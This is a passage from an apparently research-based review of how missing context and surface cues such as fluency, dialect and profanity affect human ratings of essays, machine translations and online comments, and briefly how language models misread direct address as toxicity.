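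This is useful to a department that wants to know whether changing the form will change its grades. It is much weaker evidence on whether separate criteria protect against surface cues, because the same person gave both scores. An assessor who has decided that an essay is worth 65 can choose criterion scores that come to about 65. If fluent prose had inflated the first impression, both scores would have risen together and the difference would still have been zero. The finding about experience is also hard to interpret if experienced assessors had more influence on the final grade.

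There is some direct evidence that markers want their overall and criterion scores to match. *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011) compared four ways of scoring 257 papers by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. One group of teachers gave an overall score before the criterion scores, another did the reverse, and two more groups each gave only one kind of score. On a six-point scale, the overall score averaged 2.77 when it came first, 3.00 when it came last and 2.79 when it was the only score. One teacher who gave both kinds said, "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match."

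Singer and LeMahieu recommend giving the overall score first, but order may not be the reason for the higher scores. Teachers who began with the criteria averaged 3.22 for ideas, against 2.88 from teachers who scored only the criteria. Neither group had given an overall score at that point, so both had done much the same thing. The criteria-first group had only six teachers, and they may have been lenient.

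### Giving each criterion to a different person

Halo effects are typically a problem when one person gives several scores to the same piece of work (Eckes and Jin, 2022), so a better test of separate scoring gives each criterion to different people. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) reports such a test with 2,000 explanatory essays by seventh-graders. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one criterion: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. A fifth group of 40 scored all four. Two raters from each group read every essay, and the researchers added the two raters' scores together.

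| Pair of criteria | Correlation, different raters for each criterion | Correlation, same raters for all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation is higher when the same people scored both criteria. We can also check whether the qualities themselves could be related closely enough to produce the figures in the last column. If the errors in two scores are independent, the scores can't be expected to correlate at more than

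√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

Among raters who scored everything, two people's development scores correlated at 0.43. The reliability of their combined score is therefore 2 × 0.43 ÷ 1.43, or 0.60. The same calculation for organisation gives 0.65. Even if development and organisation were really the same quality, their scores should correlate at no more than about 0.62 if the errors in them were unrelated. The actual correlation was 0.73, so raters who overrated an essay's development must have tended to overrate its organisation too.

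Separating the criteria also made the scores slightly more reliable. Correlations between two raters on the same criterion ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 when each rater scored one criterion and from 0.39 to 0.49 when each scored four, though the percentage of exact agreement hardly changed. Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to the groups at random, and they had no independent measure of how good each essay was. So we know that separation reduced halo, but not whether it made the scores more accurate.

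The correlation most relevant to surface cues, between scores for conventions and development, fell from 0.55 to 0.42 when different people scored the two. We would expect this drop if raters who scored both had let spelling affect their view of the ideas, although good ideas could also have made them more forgiving about spelling.

With a correlation of 0.42, spelling could still matter a good deal, since a rater who scores only ideas also sees the spelling. Lai and colleagues were puzzled to find a common influence on the scores even when different people had given them. This influence correlated at 0.91 with the corresponding one in the group that scored everything. This may be because all the raters responded to the same features of the essay, such as smooth prose.

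### Reading essays on a screen

A reader can lose their overview of an essay even when the whole text is available. On a screen, an examiner may see only part of a page at a time and have to scroll to compare the conclusion with the introduction. Johnson and Nádas (Research Matters, 2009) tested whether this affects marks. They had 12 examiners mark 180 GCSE English literature essays, half on paper and half on screen, and compared their marks with those two senior examiners had agreed on.

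Accuracy barely changed between paper and screen. The average mark out of 30 was 21.62 on paper and 21.73 on screen. Eleven of the 12 examiners showed no significant difference, and the twelfth was more accurate on screen. Johnson and Nádas also checked whether examiners rewarded different qualities of the essays on screen, and found no sign that they did.

However, the examiners moved back and forth through the essay on paper, while on screen they mostly read straight through. When five examiners tried to remember where they had made their first two annotations on an essay, all five could name the page for at least one on paper, but only two could on screen. The examiners also found screen marking more frustrating, and less convenient for looking back at other candidates' essays.

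Johnson and Nádas suggest that the examiners had enough spare mental capacity to make up for the extra effort. They had chosen examiners with strong records and given them a light workload, so a tired examiner marking hundreds of longer essays might not manage as well. They cite an earlier study by Fowles that found significantly lower correlations when examiners re-marked essays on screen than on paper.

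### Is an essay more than its criteria?

Some assessment researchers object to separate criteria because part of an essay's quality lies in how its parts work together. An essay could have a clear thesis and excellent evidence that supports a different thesis. One rater could correctly give it full marks for clarity, and another could correctly give it full marks for evidence. Meadows and Billington describe a version of this argument from Hughes, who warned that concentrating on individual aspects may distract a marker from the overall effect, so that the total is very reliable but not valid.

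This objection applies more strongly to splitting up the text than to splitting up the criteria. A rater who scores only evidence still has the whole essay and can notice that the evidence doesn't fit, if the rubric includes fit. But no rubric can list every way an essay might succeed, and fixed weights can't account for an argument so brilliant that poor organisation doesn't matter.

Singer and LeMahieu's results provide a limited check on the objection. Across the 257 papers, teachers who gave only an overall score averaged 2.79, and teachers who gave only criterion scores averaged 2.81. These similar averages don't refute the objection, because some essays could have been better than their parts and others worse, leaving the average unchanged.

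Charney replied in 1984 that nobody had shown that overall impressions measure true writing ability. Markers may agree on them because they all respond to easily spotted features, such as handwriting, word choice, length and spelling errors. These cues can strongly influence an overall score because the marker never has to say what the score is for. The chemistry judges' preference for wrong answers over blanks fits this view. Rezaei and Lovorn's results complicate it, because their markers had to justify every point under a named criterion and fluent writing still scored well.

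Lai and colleagues could barely distinguish voice from organisation even with separate raters, but conventions, such as spelling and grammar, were somewhat distinct from the other qualities. As a compromise, an exam board could therefore have one person score spelling and grammar and another judge ideas, organisation and voice together, which would keep most of the whole-essay judgment. The board could also correct the spelling before the second marker reads the essay so that errors don't influence the score, though a correction might occasionally change what the writer meant.

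## Translations rated sentence by sentence or as documents

In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their machine translation system had reached human parity on Chinese-to-English news translation. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the machine's translations and professional human ones from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) quotes the definition of parity the researchers used, which was no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. This definition is generous because parity becomes easier to reach when ratings are noisier or errors are hidden from the raters.

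Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, give two reasons why rating sentences in random order was standard practice at the time. Rating whole documents costs several times as much for the same number of judgements. Most systems also translated each sentence separately, so any coherence between sentences was probably luck. But human translators read the whole article, and raters who see only isolated sentences can't give them credit for it.

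### The same translations rated both ways

Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare the Microsoft system's output with the human translations. Four raters saw the Chinese text and judged adequacy (which version better expressed its meaning). Four native English speakers saw only the two English versions and judged fluency (which was better English). Each rater judged 50 whole news articles and 104 single sentences in random order, and could declare a tie. To catch careless raters, the researchers added items in which they had scrambled most of one version. The raters missed only 6 of 168.

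| Question | What raters saw | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Human share of untied judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 | 45.5% |
| Adequacy | Documents | 74 | 22 | 104 | 58.4% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 | 61.6% |
| Fluency | Documents | 44 | 57 | 99 | 69.2% |

On adequacy, the raters had no significant preference when they judged sentences, but significantly preferred the human version when they judged documents. That difference in significance doesn't by itself show that the two conditions differ. Preference for the human version rose from 45.5% for sentences to 58.4% for documents. If we treat the ratings as independent, this gives a z of about 2.5, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 75 comparisons. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because a handful of people made all the judgements and two of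 them judged each item. On fluency, the preference rose less, and the rise could easily be chance (z of about 1.4).

The sentence figures come from only two raters per question, because Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgements of the other two, who had also read the articles the sentences came from. The exclusion doesn't seem to explain the adequacy result, because the two remaining raters shifted by about as much on their own, preferring the human version in 45.5% of untied sentences and 57.6% of documents. For the other two, the figures were 56.3% and 59.1%. They may have preferred the human version more often in sentences because they remembered the articles, as we would expect if context matters, or they may just have thought less of the machine translation.

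A document also gives raters more to go on than a sentence does, even if none of its errors depend on context. Suppose the human version of each sentence has a 61.6% chance of being the more fluent, and a rater picks whichever version wins most of an article's nine sentences. The human version would then win 77% of articles, so the rise in fluency needs no special explanation. But the same calculation for adequacy, starting from 45.5%, gives 39%, and the actual figure was 58.4%. Merely adding up more sentences should have helped the machine. (If the true sentence figure were slightly above 50%, which the data allow, adding up could explain part of the rise.)

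### Errors that no single sentence reveals

Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where raters were divided over the individual sentences but strongly preferred the human translation of the whole article. One was a six-sentence article about a new app. The human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine translation gave it three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A bilingual rater might object to "Twitter" in a single sentence. But "WeChat Move" and "WeChat mobile" are both believable names for an app, and a rater who sees one of them in isolation can't know that the app had a different name two sentences earlier. Someone reading the whole article might think it was about three products.

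*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from a report on a festival in Hong Kong. The machine translation called it the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A fluency rater who saw only the second sentence would have no reason to mark it down. *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021) calls this kind of rater error "misevaluation".

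More recent systems make such errors too. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had translators check a travel review of the Great Wall of China. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room, the wall around a property and the wall of a fortress, and one system used all three for the Great Wall. Picinini and Castilho concluded that 325 of the 333 errors their translators had marked in various texts were detectable from the Portuguese alone. But the translators always had the full text, so this doesn't show how many errors they would have missed in isolated sentences.

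It is also unclear how much of the machine's disadvantage came from errors that are apparent only in context. For the 2020 paper, a bilingual researcher classified the errors in 150 sentences, seeing them in context but not knowing who or what had translated them. With each kind of error counted once per sentence, the machine translation had 237 errors and the human one had 129. Only 12 of the machine's errors and 6 of the human translator's were in the category for errors apparent only in context. This category therefore accounts for 6 of the machine's 108 extra errors, while wrong words account for 34.

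This makes context look less important than it probably is. Läubli and colleagues attributed some of the mistranslated names to inconsistency but counted them in a different category. A wrong word can also be hard to recognise without the text around it. To find out how many errors evaluators miss when they see sentences in isolation, someone would have to mark errors in the same sentences without their context and compare the two counts.

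### What else helped the machine

The adequacy result also depended on which human translation raters compared with the machine's. For the 2020 paper, the researchers ordered a second human translation, which the agency edited heavily for fluency. Raters preferred it to the machine translation in 57% of the untied adequacy judgements on sentences and 55% of those on documents, so showing whole documents did not increase its lead. The editing seems to have removed some of the content, as 62 of the 150 sentences had lost part of their meaning, compared with 34 in the machine translation. Bilingual raters need little context to spot an omission, because they can compare a single Chinese sentence with its translation.

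However, context seemed to help when raters compared the two human translations with each other. The original translation, which was more accurate, won 63% of the untied sentence judgements and 70% of the document judgements. This suggests that the effect of context depends on what is wrong with the translations, so we shouldn't expect every comparison to shift by the 13 points that Läubli and colleagues found in 2018.

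Microsoft's evaluation had another weakness besides isolation. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate. Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's ratings using only the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translations then scored significantly higher than the machine translations, so the crowd workers could detect some of the difference even though they had seen every sentence in isolation.

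Toral and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which raters judged sentences in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after. Two professional translators significantly preferred the human translations. Three bilingual language-technology researchers without translation qualifications had the same context but no significant preference between the human translations and Microsoft's. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Context may therefore be of little use to raters without the expertise to notice what it reveals. But the experiment had no group without context, so it can't show how much context helped the professionals.

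### Hidden errors or too much weight on fluency?

Isolation itself could have favoured the machine in two ways. It could have hidden errors that raters would otherwise have penalised. It could also have led raters to rely more on how well a sentence read, because they had less evidence of whether it was accurate, as in the earlier illustration with handwriting.

The fluency ratings make the hidden errors look more important. Even with isolated sentences, raters preferred the human translators' English in 61.6% of untied judgements. If the adequacy raters had relied heavily on fluency, that preference should have helped the human version, yet it won only 45.5% of their untied judgements. The second human translation shows a similar gap on isolated sentences, beating the machine by 58.2% to 20.7% on fluency but by only 46.6% to 34.6% on adequacy.

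This argument assumes that both groups of raters found the same sentences fluent, which might be wrong. Most of the adequacy raters were native speakers of Chinese, and Läubli and colleagues suggest that such raters may rate machine translation more generously because it follows the Chinese more literally. If so, the English's closeness to the wording of the source could have been a different surface cue that favoured the machine. A literal translation is easy to check word by word, and a rater with nothing else to check might mistake it for an accurate one.

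Translators' own reports also suggest that context mainly helps them judge accuracy. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, had eight translators rate sentences from 14 short documents, some in random order and some with the full text available. The translators also rated how easy it was to recognise problems, from 1 (very difficult) to 6 (very easy). For adequacy problems, the ratings were 4.1 with random sentences and 5.3 with the full text. For fluency problems, they were 4.6 and 4.9.

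This is what we would expect if isolation hides errors of meaning. A sensible rater would also rely more on fluency when judging sentences in isolation, so both explanations could be partly right. Still, a fluent mistranslation such as "Python Cultural Festival" could score well even if the rater gave fluency no extra weight, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. To measure the weight raters give to fluency, researchers would have to make sentences clumsier without changing their meaning, then check whether their adequacy scores fell further in isolation than in context.

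### Agreement about sentences and documents

Scoring whole documents may reveal more errors, but raters often disagree more about a document than about a sentence. In an earlier phase of Castilho's project, translators gave whole texts a single score. They mostly agreed less on adequacy than they did for random sentences, and in one of the two test sets some agreement figures for whole texts were below zero, which is worse than chance. One translator admitted to having been distracted, but adding a replacement didn't solve the problem. The translators also found whole texts much more tiring to assess.

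In the next phase, Castilho's translators went back to scoring each sentence but could see the full text. The table shows their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters.

| Judgement | Test set 1, random sentences | Test set 1, full text available | Test set 2, random sentences | Test set 2, full text available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
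| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Which of two translations is better | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Whether there is an error | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Agreement was still usually a little higher for random sentences, but this may only be because raters without the context missed the same errors. Castilho concluded that scoring sentences with the full text available was the more reliable way to evaluate documents, and the translators also preferred it to rating random sentences.

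In *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) found lower agreement on documents in a much larger set of ratings, taken from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Raters scored each segment, usually a sentence, and then the whole document. The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 15 points on the 100-point scale. For the four languages in both rounds, the kappa for document scores was 0.30 in 2019 and 0.34 in 2020, compared with 0.48 and 0.41 when the researchers averaged each rater's segment scores over a document.

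But the comparison favours the segment scores. Documents in these data averaged some 12 to 16 segments, so the researchers compared a single judgement with the average of a dozen or more. As with examiners' errors on different items, random errors in a rater's segment scores partly cancel out, so their average could be more reliable than the document score even if each segment score were less reliable.

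Läubli and colleagues' 2018 experiment avoided this problem because raters made one choice per sentence or per document. Kappa for adequacy was about the same for sentences (0.13 for documents and 0.14 for sentences), but kappa for fluency was higher for documents (0.32) than for sentences (0.13). These figures are rough because there were so few raters, but they suggest that whole documents aren't inherently harder to agree about. Choosing the better of two documents may be easier than scoring one.

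The WMT raters' screens also changed between the two rounds. In 2019 raters saw one segment at a time, in order, and couldn't go back. In 2020 they saw the whole document on one screen and took 68% longer to rate a set of 200 segments. Grundkiewicz and colleagues take the extra time as a sign that raters were reading the context, and consider the new format more reliable because agreement on document scores rose. However, the two rounds used different texts and systems. Agreement on documents also fell, from 0.34 to 0.28, when the researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, treating the scores as points on a continuous scale.

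### Documents assembled from several translations

Translation researchers have largely settled on the compromise Castilho's translators preferred, in which raters see the whole document but score each segment. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting scores reflect the quality of the document as a whole. They collected 18,420 judgements of English texts translated into Korean by nine machine translation systems and a human translator. Korean is a demanding case because translators have to keep politeness levels consistent and decide when to omit the subject of a sentence, which is common in Korean.

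Ten professional translators judged segments in isolation, within a coherent document translated by one system, or within a mixed document whose segments came from different systems. The mixed documents kept the original content and order, but their style, terminology and names could change from one segment to the next. The translators didn't know which condition they were in. For each segment, they highlighted errors, labelled them major or minor, and gave a score from 0 to 100. A document's score was the average of its segment scores.

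To check that the mixing was noticeable, Kim and colleagues showed three other readers pairs of six-segment passages, one coherent and one mixed, and asked which read like the work of a single consistent translator. The readers picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The translators' scores, however, hardly differed.

| | Isolated segments | Coherent documents | Mixed documents |
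|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–100) | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

Microsoft's definition of parity required only that nobody find a significant difference. Kim and colleagues set a harder test by trying to show that any difference was smaller than 3 points. In matched comparisons, coherent documents scored 1.00 point lower than mixed ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.05 points lower to 0.04 higher. The 3-point margin is fairly wide, since most neighbouring systems in the ranking were closer together than that, but the interval allows an average penalty for incoherence of at most 0.04 points.

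The translators didn't mark more errors near the joins between segments either. In all three conditions, about 50% of the errors fell in the first or last fifth of a segment. The evidence on rankings is less conclusive. The systems ranked similarly whether raters scored coherent or mixed documents, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but the confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.91 included values below the minimum of 0.667 that the researchers had set.

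One result suggests that the translators did use the context. Kim and colleagues tried to predict the document scores from the scores the same systems had received for isolated segments. The isolated scores explained 52% of the variance in the scores of mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones, though they should have predicted both equally well if context made no difference. Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that translators judged each segment separately when the surrounding text was incoherent, but let the context affect their scores when it was coherent.

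Kim and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha to argue that scores for coherent documents weren't harder to predict just because they contained more random error. Translators agreed less about the segments of coherent documents (0.15) than about isolated (0.17) or mixed ones (0.23), but they agreed most about coherent documents as a whole (0.19, compared with 0.15 and 0.13). More random error should have reduced agreement at both levels. The differences are small, though, and agreement on mixed documents was bound to be lower because different translators saw different mixtures. Kim and colleagues treat this evidence as supportive rather than decisive.

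They conclude that the translators could perceive coherence but had nowhere on the form to record it. The scores and highlighted errors all applied to individual segments, and no segment is incoherent by itself. If the app in the earlier example has three names, a rater has to decide which sentences to mark down, even though each may be acceptable. This explains why there was no overall penalty, but the regression complicates the claim that context never affected the scores. If Kim and colleagues are right about the 20%, context did change the scores of coherent documents, but it didn't make them higher on average than the scores of mixed ones.

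The experiment covers one language pair and one scoring method, and almost 45% of the judgements came from only two literary works. Mixing also only makes a text inconsistent. It can't reproduce a system's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong pronoun for someone mentioned two sentences earlier. A translator could assign that error to a particular segment, and the form might well record it. Kim and colleagues didn't test other scoring methods that have categories for errors that span sentences.

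The scores may also have been equal because the translators noticed the change in style but thought the text still conveyed the original well. In that case the form would have recorded their opinion correctly. The readers who spotted the mixed passages were asked about consistency, not quality. Asking them which passage was the better translation would have helped to tell the possible explanations apart.

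### Showing context and asking about it

Läubli and colleagues found that seeing whole documents changed raters' preferences. Kim and colleagues' result need not contradict this, because the raters in the two experiments made different kinds of judgement. Läubli and colleagues' raters chose between two complete documents, so they could count three names for one app against the machine even if every sentence was acceptable. Kim and colleagues' translators could see the whole document but had to judge it one segment at a time.

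The 2019 WMT round provides a rough comparison of these methods on the same task, translating English news into Czech. Läubli and colleagues (2020) report the gap in standardised scores between the human translation and a leading system. The gap was 11–22% when raters scored isolated segments, 24% when they scored segments in the context of the document, and 39% when they scored whole documents. Most of the increase came from scoring whole documents instead of segments in context. Standardisation could explain some of the increase if whole documents vary less in quality than single segments do.

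Asking raters for a document score may not produce a separate judgement. In the WMT data that Grundkiewicz and colleagues studied, raters gave the document score right after scoring every segment. In 2020 they spent an average of six seconds on it, and for the four languages in both rounds, it correlated at 0.92 with the average of their segment scores. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that organisers could therefore drop the document score. But the correlation might be high because raters were summarising the scores they had already given. A better test would be to ask some raters for the document score first, or to ask them specifically whether names, pronouns and style stay consistent.

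## Online comments labelled without the conversation or the speaker

Developers use posts that people have labelled by hand to train and test software that finds abusive comments. These annotators often see one post at a time, without the post it replies to or any information about its author, so a joke between friends can look just like an insult. They do see swear words and dialect, two possible surface cues. In this research, "toxic" roughly means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Some studies ask about "abusive", "offensive" or "hateful" posts instead, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

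### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that the tweet was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

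The correlation doesn't prove that annotators misread the dialect, because the tweets in the first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, and that search may have turned up different kinds of tweets in different dialects. But a classifier trained on that collection learned the association, calling 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections.

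Sap and colleagues then tested whether telling people about the speaker would change their labels. They paid online workers to judge 1,351 tweets, spread across dialects, labels and both collections. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The groups did not overlap, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. Five people in each group judged each tweet. The table gives their answers for the AAE tweets.

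| What workers saw | Number of workers | "Offensive to you": yes | "Could be offensive to anyone": yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race made them significantly less likely to be offended themselves.

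Some of the dialect penalty may come from the annotators' own attitudes, which more context might not change. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### Did workers just switch to a new cue?

Sap's workers may have replaced one cue with another. Someone who had objected to a tweet because of its dialect might now excuse it because its author was probably Black, without reading it any more carefully. This is hard to rule out because both informed groups read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and saw examples that are harmless in AAE. The workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

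The extra information also revealed less about the speaker than it seemed to, because software had guessed the dialect from the words of the tweet, and the race from the dialect. Workers got no new evidence about the speaker, as an examiner would from seeing the rest of a script. The information only helped them interpret what they could already see, as training helps an examiner.

Sap and colleagues report the effect only for AAE tweets, and they had no independent judgment of which tweets were offensive. Workers would have labelled fewer tweets offensive whether they had learned to understand the dialect or had started excusing everything by Black authors. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by including plainly insulting AAE tweets and checking whether informed workers still label them offensive.

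However, the speaker's identity isn't always a surface cue. A slur that a group has reclaimed can be friendly from a member and hostile from an outsider, so the label should take identity into account. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) had annotators judge posts containing such slurs, both as if a member of the group had written them and as if an outsider had. The annotators were more likely to find an insider's post harmful if it was sarcastic or applied the slur to someone else, and they were more accepting of outsiders who were clearly speaking out against another person's abuse. This suggests that people can consider identity together with the content of a post, though these annotators had more relevant knowledge than most crowd workers.

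Annotators often can't find out who the speaker is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes an author's membership of the community as essential context for reclaimed slurs, but the posts it studied didn't reliably show whether the author was a member. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which uses the same 300 posts to audit language models, reports that annotators therefore had to assume the author was one.

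### Showing the previous comment

Earlier comments are easier to supply than the author's identity, and annotators can draw their own conclusions from them. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups of crowd workers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment before it. The majority label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became non-toxic, so the share labelled toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4%.

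A split at least as uneven as nine to four would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so these 13 changes are weak evidence of which direction is more common. But in a larger set, where each group labelled a different 10,000 comments, the toxic share was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it. The researchers had found that workers tended to ignore longer contexts, so they asked those who saw the parent comment whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. That question may have made those workers look harder for toxicity.

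*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on news comments, found the opposite. It compared existing labels for 10,000 comments, from raters who couldn't see the parent comment, with new labels from raters who could. When raters could see the parent comment, the share who considered a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%.

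Some of this imbalance could come from the number of raters. Xenos and colleagues report ten without context and five with it, and ten people are more likely than five to include someone who objects. If every rater had a 5% chance of calling a comment toxic, regardless of context, the score would fall for 31% of comments and rise for 21%. The majority verdicts are less sensitive to the number of raters, and 94.7% of them stayed the same. Yet *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that the share of comments called toxic by at least half their raters fell from 7.2% to 1.2%. The two sets of labels came from different projects, so the second group of raters may have been more lenient.

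### Swear words with and without the thread

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) is a better-controlled study that also measured how closely labels followed a surface cue. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets with all the available earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the tweets in isolation. They labelled 18% of the tweets as abusive in isolation and 10% with the thread.

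In one example, a tweet joking about making a rude phone call gets a reply whose author plays along, saying with a swear word that they are hanging up. The reply sounds like the end of an angry call when read without the previous tweet.

Menini and colleagues measured the association between profanity and the label "abusive" with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Phi was 0.77 when workers saw tweets in isolation and 0.39 when they saw the thread. Some of that drop is automatic, because phi can't reach 1 unless profane tweets and abusive tweets are equally common. If, for example, 18% of the tweets contained profanity, workers would have called 81% of the profane tweets abusive in isolation but only 35% with the thread. For tweets without profanity, the share would have stayed at about 4%.

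This is stronger evidence than the dialect experiment that context can weaken the influence of a surface cue, because nobody told the workers to excuse swearing. It fits the earlier cue-weight calculation, in which better evidence of substance reduces the weight on style. The study had no independent check on which tweets were abusive, so although workers relied less on profanity, we don't know how many of their new labels were correct.

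Menini and colleagues also observe that workers found less abuse in longer threads. When workers saw the thread, they labelled 12% of tweets abusive if there was one earlier tweet and 6% if there were six or more. Without the thread, the figures for the same tweets were 20% and 14%. Showing the thread reduced the abusive share by about eight points in both cases, so the tweets in long threads were probably milder to begin with.

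### What a small average change can hide

In the Wikipedia study, context changed only 5% of labels, but most comments were labelled harmless either way. Of the 11 comments that workers called toxic in isolation, four were no longer called toxic with context. Workers called 16 comments toxic with context, and a moderator relying on the isolated labels would have missed nine of them.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 Reddit replies by searching for hateful words in either the reply or its parent. One group of workers saw the replies with their parents, and a separate group saw the replies alone. Both groups labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (objecting to someone else's hate) or neutral.

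| Label with the parent shown | Hate when shown alone | Counter-hate when shown alone | Neutral when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

When annotators could see the parent comment, they labelled 28% of replies as hate, 23% as counter-hate and 49% as neutral. From these shares and the table, we estimate that about 25% of replies were labelled as hate without the parent. The share of hate therefore differed by only about three points, although about 38% of the individual labels were different. Some labels would have differed anyway, because two groups of people never agree completely.

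Replies that object to hate are especially likely to be mislabelled when annotators can't see the parent comment. About one in six of the replies labelled as hate without the parent turned out to be counter-hate. In one case, someone calls women stupid and hate-filled, and the reply uses a swear word to suggest that he might deserve how they treat him. An annotator who sees only the reply wouldn't know that the insult responds to an attack on women.

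A large effect on a small group can also be hard to see in the average. If AAE tweets made up 5% of a collection, the 12-point fall in Sap's race condition would lower the overall share of tweets labelled offensive by only 0.6 points. A platform that looked only at that figure might conclude that the speaker didn't matter.

This may be why early classifiers seemed to gain little from context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues later found that adding it clearly reduced the errors of Google's Perspective classifier, but only on comments whose human scores changed by at least 20 points with context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites earlier studies, some with gains of two to six points and others with negligible or negative effects. *Context Matters*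 (2025) reports that four models classified Twitter replies substantially better when given features of the parent tweet.

### Threats that look harmless in isolation

Context can also reveal abuse in a post that has no obvious warning signs. In *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) had ten trained annotators label 10,759 YouTube comments about COVID-19. The annotators first labelled complete discussion threads, then isolated comments in random order. Two annotators labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice.

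The share of comments that annotators called acceptable was 2.5 percentage points higher when they saw the comments in isolation. When a comment was labelled "violent" in one round and "acceptable" in the other, the violent label came from the round with context in 62 cases and from the isolated round in 23. One comment suggested disinfecting a room with a bomb. Both annotators who saw it in isolation found it acceptable, but both who knew the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent.

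Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.035 higher on average when annotators had context, and it improved for eight of the ten. The improvement was clearer for replies than for comments that started a thread. Ljubešić and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of quality, but a hostile thread could also lead two annotators to the same unfair reading of a comment.

### Language models and the word "you"

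Yue and Vance had language models label news comments and found that they often mistook direct address for toxicity. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or related words such as "your" at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, the share Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

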